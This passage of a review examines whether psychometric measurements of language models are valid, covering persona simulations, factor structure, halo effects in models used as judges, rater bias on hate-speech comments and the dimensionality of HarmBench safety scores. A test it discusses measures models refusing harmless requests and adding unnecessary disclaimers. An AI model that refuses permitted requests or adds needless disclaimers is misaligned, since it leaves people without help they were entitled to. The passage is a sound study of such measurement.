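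Sühr and colleagues also point out that a human-looking average is weak evidence of a human-like trait. If a model chooses 4 on a five-point scale for every item, and half the items are reverse-scored, its average after recoding is 3. In one human reference sample, average Big Five scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model whose answers don't depend on the questions could therefore seem to have an ordinary personality. Balancing forward and reverse items keeps response bias out of the correlations but also hides it in the average score, so an analyst should report the bias separately.

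Their alternative is to develop tests for AI systems. Contreras did this with 300 items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. About half of the direct statements were reverse-keyed. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Guardedness was nearly unrelated to the other four, with correlations no larger than 0.09 in absolute value. Answers from a panel of models can therefore separate into distinct traits when the items describe what models do.

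The factors were very similar in two halves of the data, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so this mainly shows that the answers were repeatable. Better evidence comes from repeating the analysis without each developer's models in turn, which left at least 90% of the items on their original factor. (Verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's models.)

The larger problem is that the factors may not reflect how the models behave. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing for the same five traits. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for guardedness, which people rated most reliably. The models' rankings also depended on the form of the question. Their order on statements was unrelated to their order on multiple-choice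 scenarios about the same kind of behaviour. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, two methods of measuring one trait should agree, and here they did not. The models kept the five traits apart in their self-descriptions, but this is little evidence about whether the traits are distinct in their behaviour.

The objection to human tests is weaker when a model simulates people. A pollster who asks a model to answer as a farmer wants the answers that farmers would give, so human data are a sensible comparison. Some researchers, however, dispute that invariance is the right standard for that comparison.

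### One model answering as many people

In a persona study, one model answers as every persona, so its response bias can make separate traits look merged only if the bias varies between personas.

*Plausible but Not Valid* asked 37 models to answer as 100 real Lithuanian employees, drawn from a survey of 263. Each prompt described one employee with facts such as age, role, sector and the amount of recent change at work, but gave none of the employee's answers. The models then filled in four questionnaires, with 68 items in total, on work performance, work engagement, attitudes to change and engagement with change. Each questionnaire has three subscales.

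To compare the factor structures, the researchers used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which measures how similar the loadings of a human factor (λ_H) and a model factor (λ_M) are across the items:

congruence = Σ λ_H λ_M / √(Σ λ_H² × Σ λ_M²)

Researchers conventionally call congruence coefficients from 0.85 to 0.94 fair similarity. But if all the loadings are positive, the coefficient can be high even when the pattern is wrong. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 among people, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 in a model's answers. The pattern is reversed, yet the congruence is 1.60/1.78, or 0.90.

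The researchers used a permutation test to estimate how much congruence would arise by chance. They shuffled the item labels on the model's loadings 500 times. After each shuffle, they rematched the factors to the human ones and recalculated the congruence coefficient. A model passed if its actual coefficient exceeded about 95% or more of the shuffled values.

| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models that passed |
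|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest congruence, but most of it was attributable to chance. Work performance had slightly lower congruence and much clearer evidence of a real match. (Seven models are missing from its row because the factor analysis produced no usable solution, and the last two rows each count two such models as failures.)

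The success on work performance may be weaker evidence than it seems, because one of that questionnaire's three subscales measures counterproductive behaviour and the other two measure good performance. A model that only separated good conduct from bad would reproduce part of the human structure. A failed test is also ambiguous, since 100 personas may be too few to detect a real match.

The HTMT ratio gives more direct evidence about merged concepts. It exceeded 0.85 for 4 of the 12 pairs (33%) of subscales within the same questionnaire in the human data, and for an average of 67% of the pairs in the simulated data. Only one model, Qwen 3.5 397B, matched the human figure. For two models, the ratio exceeded 0.85 on 11 of the 12 pairs.

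The researchers also fitted a bifactor model, in which each item measures a general trait as well as a specific one. On all four questionnaires, the general trait accounted for a larger share of the common variance in the simulated answers than in the human ones, by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes this as movement towards a single evaluative axis. When the model treats a persona as a good employee, it gives favourable answers on subscales that real employees answer more independently. This can mislead analysts. The simulated answers produced significant indirect effects, in which one construct appears to influence another through a third, on four of seven paths that showed none in people.

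This is the best evidence of merged concepts among the questionnaire studies, because people and models answered the same items, so the human data serve as a reference. But the prompts may be partly responsible for the apparent merging. Real employees differ in many ways, while the simulated ones differ systematically only in the few facts that the prompt provides. If being a manager raises both vigour and dedication, and the prompt contains little else that affects either, the two will correlate strongly even if the model can distinguish them. A researcher could test this with prompts that vary vigour and dedication independently.

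The study offers two other mechanisms as hypotheses. A model may reduce a detailed persona to one quality, such as "hardworking", and apply it throughout, or it may choose a number early on and reuse it for items with similar wording. The researchers tried splitting the questionnaire into separate prompts, which changed the answers considerably, but they calculated the factor and HTMT results only for the version with all items in one prompt.

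### What happens when one fact about a persona changes

The same study tested whether the model merged groups of people by changing one fact in a persona's description and asking the model to answer again. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations across the 12 subscales, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Swapping higher education for secondary education moved the answers by 0.33, compared with a human difference of 0.44, although only 15 of the real employees had secondary education. Swapping gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data showed no significant gender difference on any subscale.

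The models clearly distinguished managers from non-managers. Their answers moved in the same direction as the human difference in 99.6% of model-subscale combinations. The close match in size is harder to interpret, because real managers may also differ from other employees in age, experience and sector, whereas the swap changed only the role. If those other differences account for part of the human gap, a model that produces the whole gap from the role alone exaggerates the effect of being a manager.

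The gender result is too small to classify with confidence. Some models responded to gender consistently, which would count as using group as a cue if men and women really answer alike. But only 24% of the 263 employees were men, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. The data therefore don't show that an effect of 0.06 is either wrong or too small.

The researchers also divided each average shift by the spread of the shifts across personas instead of by the human standard deviation. The role effect was then 1.07, compared with 0.46 in humans. The larger figure mainly reflects how uniformly the models moved the personas, rather than an exaggerated effect.

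### Testing real and simulated respondents together

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies. Each fitted multi-group factor models to answers from about 300 people in the United Kingdom and about 300 personas simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The prompts gave each persona's age and gender, and in three of the studies its ethnicity. The first two studies used existing scales. For the other two, the researchers used simulated answers to choose the items and factors, then recruited people to see whether the same structure held in their answers.

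| Scale | Structure based on | Configural CFI | Change at metric level | Change at scalar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | Human answers | 0.894 | −0.041 | −0.091 |
| Confidence with digital technology | Human answers | 0.953 | −0.016 | −0.031 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | Simulated answers | 0.980 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
| Anxiety about AI | Simulated answers | 0.962 | −0.006 | −0.007 |

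With the usual limit of 0.01, the climate scale failed from the start and the technology scale failed at the metric level, although Cipriani and colleagues count that as partial support. Both new scales reached scalar invariance if a fall of 0.011 is counted as close enough to the limit. Residual invariance failed in all four studies, which isn't surprising because the researchers averaged each persona's answers over three versions of the prompt, and averaging changes the amount of random error.

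The new scales may have done better because the researchers used the simulated answers to choose items that formed clear factors. Items on which the model mixed up traits were therefore less likely to be kept. The human answers came later, so the simulated answers did predict the good fit among people. But success with items selected this way doesn't show that a model can reproduce the structure of a typical human questionnaire.

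Even scalar invariance doesn't rule out merged concepts, because the test leaves the factor correlations free. The technology study gives some evidence about these correlations, since each persona had the same age and gender as a particular real person. All six simulated subscales correlated most with the real subscale for solving problems, at 0.29 to 0.35. If the subscales were distinct, each should correlate most with its real counterpart. Simulated confidence in communicating online, for example, correlated at 0.35 with real problem-solving and 0.30 with real communication.

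The simulated subscales were therefore almost interchangeable as predictors of what real people said. The model may have merged the concepts, but the prompts are again a plausible cause. The personas differed only in age and gender, and a model can't predict six separate kinds of confidence from those two facts unless they affect each kind differently. Cipriani and colleagues also acknowledge the more basic objection that random variation in a single model's output is not the same as differences between people.

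The study also tested for invariance between simulated men and women. Both new scales passed all four levels. This could mean that the AI model had merged the genders, but the study doesn't report a matching test on real men and women for comparison. On the climate scale, requiring equal intercepts reduced CFI to 0.64. This suggests that the AI model used gender as a cue, answering some items differently for men and women with the same trait level, but the evidence is weak because the factor model already fitted the simulated answers badly before this constraint.

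### Training a model on separate trait scores

A model's answers can have poor factor structure even when the prompt specifies each trait. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a separate score for each of the Big Five and asked it to answer as a person with that profile. On 20 personality items, the average congruence with human factors was 0.46 when the prompt described the scores in words, 0.50 when it gave numbers, and 0.28 when it included no trait information. Two random halves of the human sample had a congruence of 0.99 with each other.

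Milano and Marocco then supplied the traits differently. They kept the original model fixed and trained a small set of additional parameters that convert five trait scores into changes in the model's internal processing. They trained these parameters on 15,775 people's answers to 30 personality items. To create a simulated population, they drew trait scores with the same averages and correlations as the human scores, and sampled each answer from the probabilities that the model assigned to the numbers 1 to 5.

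On the 20 items left out of this training, congruence rose to 0.85, and a larger model, Llama-3-8B, reached 0.87. On a different Big Five questionnaire, both models reached about 0.80. When the researchers replaced the language model with a small network that received a numerical summary of each item's text, congruence on the 20 items fell to 0.40. This suggests that the original model already had useful information about how the items relate to the traits, and that describing a personality in the prompt didn't fully use it.

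The repair is incomplete. The correlations between simulated factors had the same signs as in people, but this was partly guaranteed because the researchers had built the human correlations into the trait scores. Even so, the overall error in those correlations was about three times the error between two halves of the human sample.

Milano and Marocco also gave the simulated population a questionnaire about grit, which was not part of the training. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit, as it is in people, so the simulation had not reduced everything to a single good-to-bad dimension. But grit and openness correlated at 0.37 in the simulation, compared with 0.08 among people who answered the same items. When they controlled for the other four traits, openness had a coefficient of 0.16 in the simulated data and 0.02 in the human data. The training separated the Big Five much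 better than a prompt did, but simulated people with one desirable trait were still too likely to have others.

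## Do models used as judges and raters confuse the criteria they score?

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers (as judges) or to label human-written texts (as raters). This is the most direct setting for finding merged concepts, because a single model scores the same texts on several named criteria. Researchers can compare the correlations between its scores with those between human ratings of the same texts, and they can edit a text to change one criterion at a time. Response bias also matters less than in a panel, because a bias that is the same for every text doesn't affect the correlations between one judge's scores.

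The main difficulty is that scores on separate criteria can correlate for two reasons. A rater's general impression can affect its score on each criterion, which is called halo, but good texts are also often good in several ways.

### Edits that should lower only one score

Halo was already a concern with the language models of 2023. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score summaries on four criteria. Most correlations between its scores on different criteria were much higher than those between human experts' scores. Its scores on one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores on a different criterion better than their scores on the same one.

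To find out what the scores responded to, the researchers defined 11 quality criteria and designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to lower one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it. For example, a spelling mistake should lower grammaticality and fluency but not coherence. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 texts, and 40 human annotators judged a sample. When the annotators had detailed definitions, their judgments of which criteria an edit affected matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

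The table shows the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores for three of the edits, with the intended target in bold.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | **3.68** |

Adding a false but well-written sentence to a text lowered its grammar score almost as much as its accuracy score. The confusion was weaker in the other direction, with spelling mistakes lowering the non-contradiction score by only a third as much as the grammaticality score. The coherence score barely changed when sentences were reordered but fell by 2.91 when the facts were wrong, so it mostly measured something other than coherence. Not every error had such a large effect on other scores, since adding unsupported details lowered the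 score for avoiding hallucination by 2.17 and the coherence score by only 0.22.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst on both. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The scores still converged when the prompt left the criterion blank, which suggests that the models were using a default idea of quality. These models are now old, so the sizes of their errors are weak evidence about current judges.

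The experiment is still a good template because it tests for both kinds of failure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit preserves the construct and to change it when a minimal edit alters the construct. A judge that always gives the same score would meet the first requirement. Reordering the sentences hardly changed GPT-3.5's grammaticality score, but this is weak evidence that it kept grammar and coherence apart, because its coherence score hardly changed either.

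*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) notes that targeted edits are hard to construct for some criteria, such as the relevance of a summary. It also warns against the easier check of whether a judge's score correlates best with human ratings of the same criterion. A score can pass this check and still depend partly on the other criteria.

### Five criteria that rise and fall together

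In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B) confuse criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries from users of a chatbot comparison site. For each query, a judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. In one set of comparisons, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the judges. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges can't meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

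The correlations alone don't justify this conclusion. The answers in that set came from models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. The tiny model's answers were probably less correct, less complete and worse written, and a judge that kept these criteria apart would say so. Suppose an answer's true score on each criterion is the sum of its general quality Q and a specific merit S that is unrelated to its other merits. A perfect judge's scores on two criteria would then correlate at

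r = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(S))

This reaches 0.93 if the standard deviation of general quality is about 3.6 times that of the specific merits, which is plausible when the models differ so much in ability.

The criteria also overlap by definition. The judges' instructions define correctness to include following the user's requests about style and formatting, and they say that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A judge that followed these instructions would produce correlated scores even without a halo effect.

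Feuer and colleagues also had judges score some criteria separately. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The researchers take this as evidence that scoring everything at once didn't cause the problem. We would also expect a stable ranking if some models really were better on every criterion.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same difficulty with internal consistency, a statistic that Feuer and colleagues also report. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists for which Zhu already knew the correct verdicts. On 180 answers, the consistency coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the answers varied in quality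 moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends reporting such a statistic alongside its value for error-free verdicts. Similarly, a correlation of 0.93 between two criteria is hard to interpret without the correlation between accurate scores for the same answers.

Human ratings can supply that reference only if the raters themselves keep the criteria apart. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that the experts who rated SummEval, a standard set of 1,600 news summaries, separated its four criteria, while the crowd workers rated them almost interchangeably. A judge with a strong halo could therefore look normal when compared with the crowd workers.

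Feuer and colleagues also measured how well the five scores predicted each judge's overall verdict. Even the better of two regression models left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained with reasoning and 87–91% without.

Unlike the correlations, these figures measure how well the five scores explain a judge's verdict. A poor fit may mean that the verdict depends on something outside the rubric, but it doesn't show that the judge merges the criteria. The figures also overstate how far the judges departed from their instructions. The judges were told to weight the criteria differently for each task, so a regression with one set of weights for all 500 queries would leave some variance unexplained even for a judge that followed the instructions. The researchers also couldn't extract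 about 13–17% of DeepSeek's scores in the relevant comparisons and recorded them as "no preference".

### Separating halo from overall quality

Researchers who study human examiners often remove overall quality statistically before they measure halo. Sunkavalli did the same with language models in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), and he fixed his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies. The average raw correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, compared with 0.64 for the human scores. These correlations partly reflect real differences in writing ability, so Sunkavalli doesn't treat them as evidence of halo.

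To remove those differences, he fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the one-parameter item response model to include raters:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_{k−1} is the same for the next lower score. θ is the quality of the essay, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to score k. For example, if θ = 2, δ = 1 and τ_k = 0.5, the log odds of score k over score k−1 are 0.5 for a rater of average severity (α = 0). If the rater gives one of these two scores, the chance that it is the higher one is 62%. For a stricter rater with α = 1, the chance is 38%.

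To measure residual halo, the analyst subtracts this model's predicted score from each actual score and divides by the model's expected standard deviation. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points for grammar and 100 for argument, each with a standard deviation of 40. The judge gives 160 and 140, so both standardized residuals are +1. If the residuals for grammar and argument tend to be high or low together across essays, the judge's opinion of the whole essay may be affecting both scores. The analyst then correlates the residuals for each pair of competencies and averages the ten correlations.

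The judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli first compared them with trained human raters who had scored two sets of American school essays from ASAP, a public collection. The human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by just enough to meet the preregistered margin of 0.10. But the human raters and the models had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria.

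Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores. The result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges' range | Judges' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved, partly because he added this check after seeing the first result.

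The human figures changed a great deal between the two analyses, even though the human scores were the same. One likely reason is that the number of raters differed. The model estimates θ from everyone's scores, so with only two raters, each rater's scores make up half of the estimate, and their general impression largely disappears from the residuals. Suppose raters differ as much in their general impressions of an essay as in their errors on each criterion, and θ is the simple average of all scores on four criteria. The expected residual halo is then about 0.27 with two raters and 0.47 with 13, even though the raters behave identically. The original comparison may have made people look less prone to halo than the judges because it included fewer human raters.

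The joint analysis may have the opposite problem. Eleven of its 13 raters were language models, so any opinion they shared would count as the essay's quality rather than as halo, and human raters who disagreed with that opinion would have correlated residuals. Automated judges often do agree with one another more than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured agreement on essays by English learners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.38 among four automated judges and 0.18 between the judges and the human labels.

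*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to ratings of summaries by people and by language models. Doing so would stop one group's ratings from determining θ for the other. A fair comparison of halo would also need the same number of raters in each group. Even then, a general impression shared by every rater would be counted as part of θ, just as a bias shared by every item in a DIF analysis looks like impact, a real difference between the groups.

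### Scoring criteria together or one at a time

When a judge scores all the criteria in one response, its earlier scores and comments can influence the later ones. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 Brazilian essays. When the judges scored each competency in a separate call, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This is good evidence that some of the halo comes from scoring the criteria together, because we wouldn't expect a judge that couldn't distinguish them at all to separate them better in separate calls.

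*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examined whether individual verdicts change between the two formats. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both formats for 88.7% of criteria. But all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations, because each conversation had many criteria and one change broke the match. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, since repeating an evaluation in the same format gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time. On a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between the formats rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

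This interference can also push scores apart, which is the opposite of halo. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it scored them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it scored them together. An analyst should therefore measure how the correlations between criteria change, as well as how often the verdicts change.

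Scoring criteria separately does not always give better verdicts. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it scored the criteria separately (83.0%) than when it scored them together (81.5%). The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed more often when it scored them together (77.3% versus 72.9%). The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can provide useful context. They also trained models to match their joint verdicts to their separate ones, which raised Qwen3-8B's consistency on the scientific questions from 77% to 91%. That training would preserve any mistakes the model makes when it scores a criterion alone.

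Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two formats on nine sets of texts with human labels, and the format didn't change their main conclusions. In both formats, on criteria with graded scores, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Separate calls can therefore reduce halo without correcting errors that the judges share.

A judge can also separate two criteria while misunderstanding one of them. Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score each SummEval criterion in a separate call. On fluency, agreement with the experts was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, where 0 is chance. The instructions may be partly to blame, because they asked for text with no formatting problems and all the summaries were in lowercase. If a fluency score mostly reflects missing capital letters, it may correlate only weakly with coherence, and an analyst who looked only at that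 correlation would wrongly conclude that the judge understood fluency.

### Do raters measure hate speech on the same scale as people?

The many-facet model can also show whether raters apply a criterion differently to different groups. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses it to study how nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate the hate-speech comments that Kennedy and colleagues collected. Here, θ is how hateful a comment is, δ is the difficulty of one of the ten rating items, and α is again the rater's severity. A rater with a high α needs a more hateful comment before giving a high score.

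Sachdeva and Boudol first estimated a scale from the language models' ratings alone. It ranked 5,990 comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The items at the milder end, such as respect and insult, had similar spacing on both scales. At the severe end, dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. The models also had a relatively low threshold for the item on whether a comment is hate speech.

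The researchers then fixed the comment scores and item difficulties at their human values and let each model's severity differ by item. Of the 90 combinations of model and item, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models applied the hate-speech label more readily than expected. They were generally stricter about the three most severe items.

For example, about 88% of both the human raters and the models said that a comment about violence against disabled people called for violence. But 75% of the people also said that it called for mass killing, compared with 11% of the models. On this comment, the models distinguished violence from genocide more than people did.

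The models may also confuse hate speech with a much broader category. After reading the comments with the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models tend to apply the hate-speech label whenever negative language appears near the name of an identity group. A researcher could test this by writing comments that mention a group but criticize something unrelated, then checking whether the models still apply the label.

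### Do the models use the target group as a cue?

To test for effects of the group a comment targets, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term to the model:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

Here β is the extra severity a model shows towards comments about a particular group, with θ and δ still fixed at their human values. This is a test of differential rater functioning, the equivalent of DIF for raters. The researchers report exp(β) as an odds ratio. A value of 1.35 means that the model's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers equal the odds predicted by its overall severity divided by 1.35.

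Of the 126 effects estimated, one for each combination of nine models and 14 target groups, 82 were significant. All nine models had odds ratios below 1 for comments about Muslims, meaning that they flagged these comments more readily than expected. Most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds for flagging, while the less capable ones all had lower thresholds.

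Significance is a poor guide to the size of these effects because the study includes so many ratings. The joint test gave a chi-square of 2,723 for 135 terms, so a typical effect was about 4.5 standard errors from zero. That would be an odds ratio of about 1.25 if the standard error were 0.05, but only 1.09 if it were 0.02. By comparison, reversing the order of the items made four of the models significantly stricter, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 1.84. A target-group effect of 1.09 would be much smaller than any of these order effects.

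A significant β does not by itself show that a model uses the target group as a cue, because the result depends on whether the human ratings are fair. All nine models agree about Muslims, which could reflect a bias they share, or the human raters may have underestimated how hateful those comments were.

The models' disagreement over comments about Black people is stronger evidence. An error in the human scores would shift β by the same amount for every model, so it couldn't explain why some models have higher thresholds than others. Whatever the correct scores are, at least some models must judge these comments more harshly or more leniently than their usual severity would predict.

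The models may still be responding to something other than the group. For example, comments about Black people might more often contain reclaimed slurs, which some models could interpret better than others. The kind of hostility may also differ between groups. Since the models are stricter than people about calls for violence, they could seem too lenient towards a group that receives many violent threats. The equation for target groups doesn't include the differences in severity between items that the researchers found earlier.

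The Rasch model's assumptions could produce similar errors. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the standard version assumes, perhaps unrealistically, that all raters are equally consistent and all items equally discriminating. If an AI model's scores rise less steeply with hatefulness than people's do, the AI model will seem lenient towards any group whose comments are unusually hateful. Noise in θ could also cause such errors, since some comments had only four human raters.

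The study therefore shows that the models' ratings are not invariant across target groups relative to the human scale, but it doesn't establish that the group itself causes the difference. A more direct test would change only the group named in a comment. The two versions might not be equally hateful, though, because a stereotype about one group may make little sense when applied to another.

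## Do benchmark scores merge behaviours that models keep apart?

A benchmark score can merge two behaviours that every model keeps apart. Suppose a safety test contains 50 requests for help with making weapons and 50 requests for copyrighted song lyrics. One model refuses every weapons request and supplies all the lyrics, while another does the reverse. Both score 50%, although each tells the two kinds of request apart perfectly.

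A factor model fitted to a panel of models can reveal this. If every model treated the two kinds of request alike, each would have the same level on both traits, and φ across the panel would be 1. A φ well below 1 therefore means that at least some models respond to the two kinds differently. As with the questionnaires, a φ near 1 wouldn't show that the models treat them alike, because the same developers may train their models to refuse both.

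### One score for three kinds of harmful request

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five safety benchmarks into one number. Four of the five contain harmful requests that a model should decline. On three of these, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%.

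The analysis covers 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. Of these, 199 standard items ask directly for something harmful, 99 contextual items embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 copyright items ask the model to reproduce protected text. Two language models graded every response, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it the top score. (Both judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, were also among the 81 models.)

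The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several item response models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the item response model gave to the actual outcome. A lower log-loss is better, and always predicting a 67% chance of a pass would give about 0.63. The last column below converts each log-loss back into a typical value of p.

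| Item response model | Dimensions | Log-loss | Typical p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Rasch, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.263 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per subject of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-parameter model gives each item a minimum pass rate, however low the respondent's trait level. It was the best of the one-dimensional models, but the two-parameter model with three dimensions beat it in all five random splits of the data. Dividing the items by subject, such as cybercrime or harassment, improved the predictions only slightly more.

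The copyright trait correlated with the other two at only 0.451 and 0.603, so the overall score mixes different behaviours. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training. A model that hasn't memorized a song's lyrics can pass without refusing anything. The low correlations therefore don't show that models have a separate concept of copyright harm.

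The evidence for separating standard from contextual requests is weaker, since their traits correlated at 0.785. If the 81 models were independent and the traits free of measurement error, the 95% interval would run from about 0.68 to 0.86. Its upper limit would fall in the range that Rönkkö and Cho call a marginal problem. The real interval is probably wider, because many of the models share a developer. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, using two dimensions instead of one reduced log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278. The improvement appeared in all five new splits, but Stewart and colleagues don't regard it as proof of two distinct constructs. The contextual items might depend more on how well a model handles long prompts.

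### A sign of failed estimation

The log-loss of 0.470 for the one-dimensional two-parameter model is suspicious. The Rasch model is a special case of it, in which every item has the same discrimination. The two-parameter model should therefore fit the responses used to estimate it at least as well as the Rasch model does, even if it also fits noise and so predicts new responses worse. Stewart and colleagues report the Akaike information criterion, which combines the fit to those responses with a penalty for extra parameters. Removing the penalty from their figures gives a log-loss of about 0.47 for the two-parameter model and 0.31 for the Rasch model, so the software can't have found the best-fitting parameter values for the two-parameter model.

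*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* suggests a possible cause. It tested the same software library and approximate method, variational inference, on other benchmarks. In the two-parameter model, the method pushed the discrimination estimates towards zero, and they had an average correlation of only 0.13 with those from another method. The two methods agreed closely on the Rasch model's difficulties, with an average correlation of 0.93.

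Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 would therefore greatly exaggerate the case for three dimensions. The two Rasch models give a fairer comparison, and the fall from 0.330 to 0.263 still supports the conclusion that HarmBench measures more than one trait. The analysis without copyright items is less reliable because it used the same kind of one-dimensional model that had failed on the full set, so poor estimation could explain some of the small advantage for two dimensions.

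### Why differences between developers seemed to disappear

Stewart and colleagues also tested for DIF between 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated ability and applied the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to each item. They set the threshold by simulating 5,000 datasets without DIF and choosing a value that the most extreme item exceeded in only 5% of them. Thirteen items exceeded the threshold when they matched models on the overall score, but only one did when they matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability.

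One explanation is that matching on the overall score paired models that weren't comparable. Suppose one developer's models are better at the copyright items and the other's are better at the standard ones. A model from each developer with the same total will then tend to differ on both types, and many items will seem to have DIF. Matching models on their score for each type removes the problem, just as matching on geometry scores would for the geometry questions in Zieky's mathematics test.

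The other explanation is that the finer matching hid a real bias. The researchers estimated each model's copyright ability from the same copyright items they tested for bias. If the judges preferred the way one developer's models decline such requests, those models would pass more often on every copyright item. The analysis would count this as higher ability, because a bias shared by all the items looks like impact. Stewart and colleagues accept that their results can't rule out real differences between developers within a type.

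The fall from 13 to 1 also depends on the strict threshold. With a separate 5% threshold for each item, the number of flagged items fell from 94 to 50, and chance alone would produce about 20. Some differences between developers may therefore remain after the finer matching. However, both counts may be too high, because the simulations treated the models as independent and models from one developer often share training methods.

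Neither explanation implies that a model conflates groups. The groups here are the models' developers, and the prompts don't mention them, so a model can't use them as a cue. The DIF results are evidence about whether HarmBench scores mean the same thing for both developers.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

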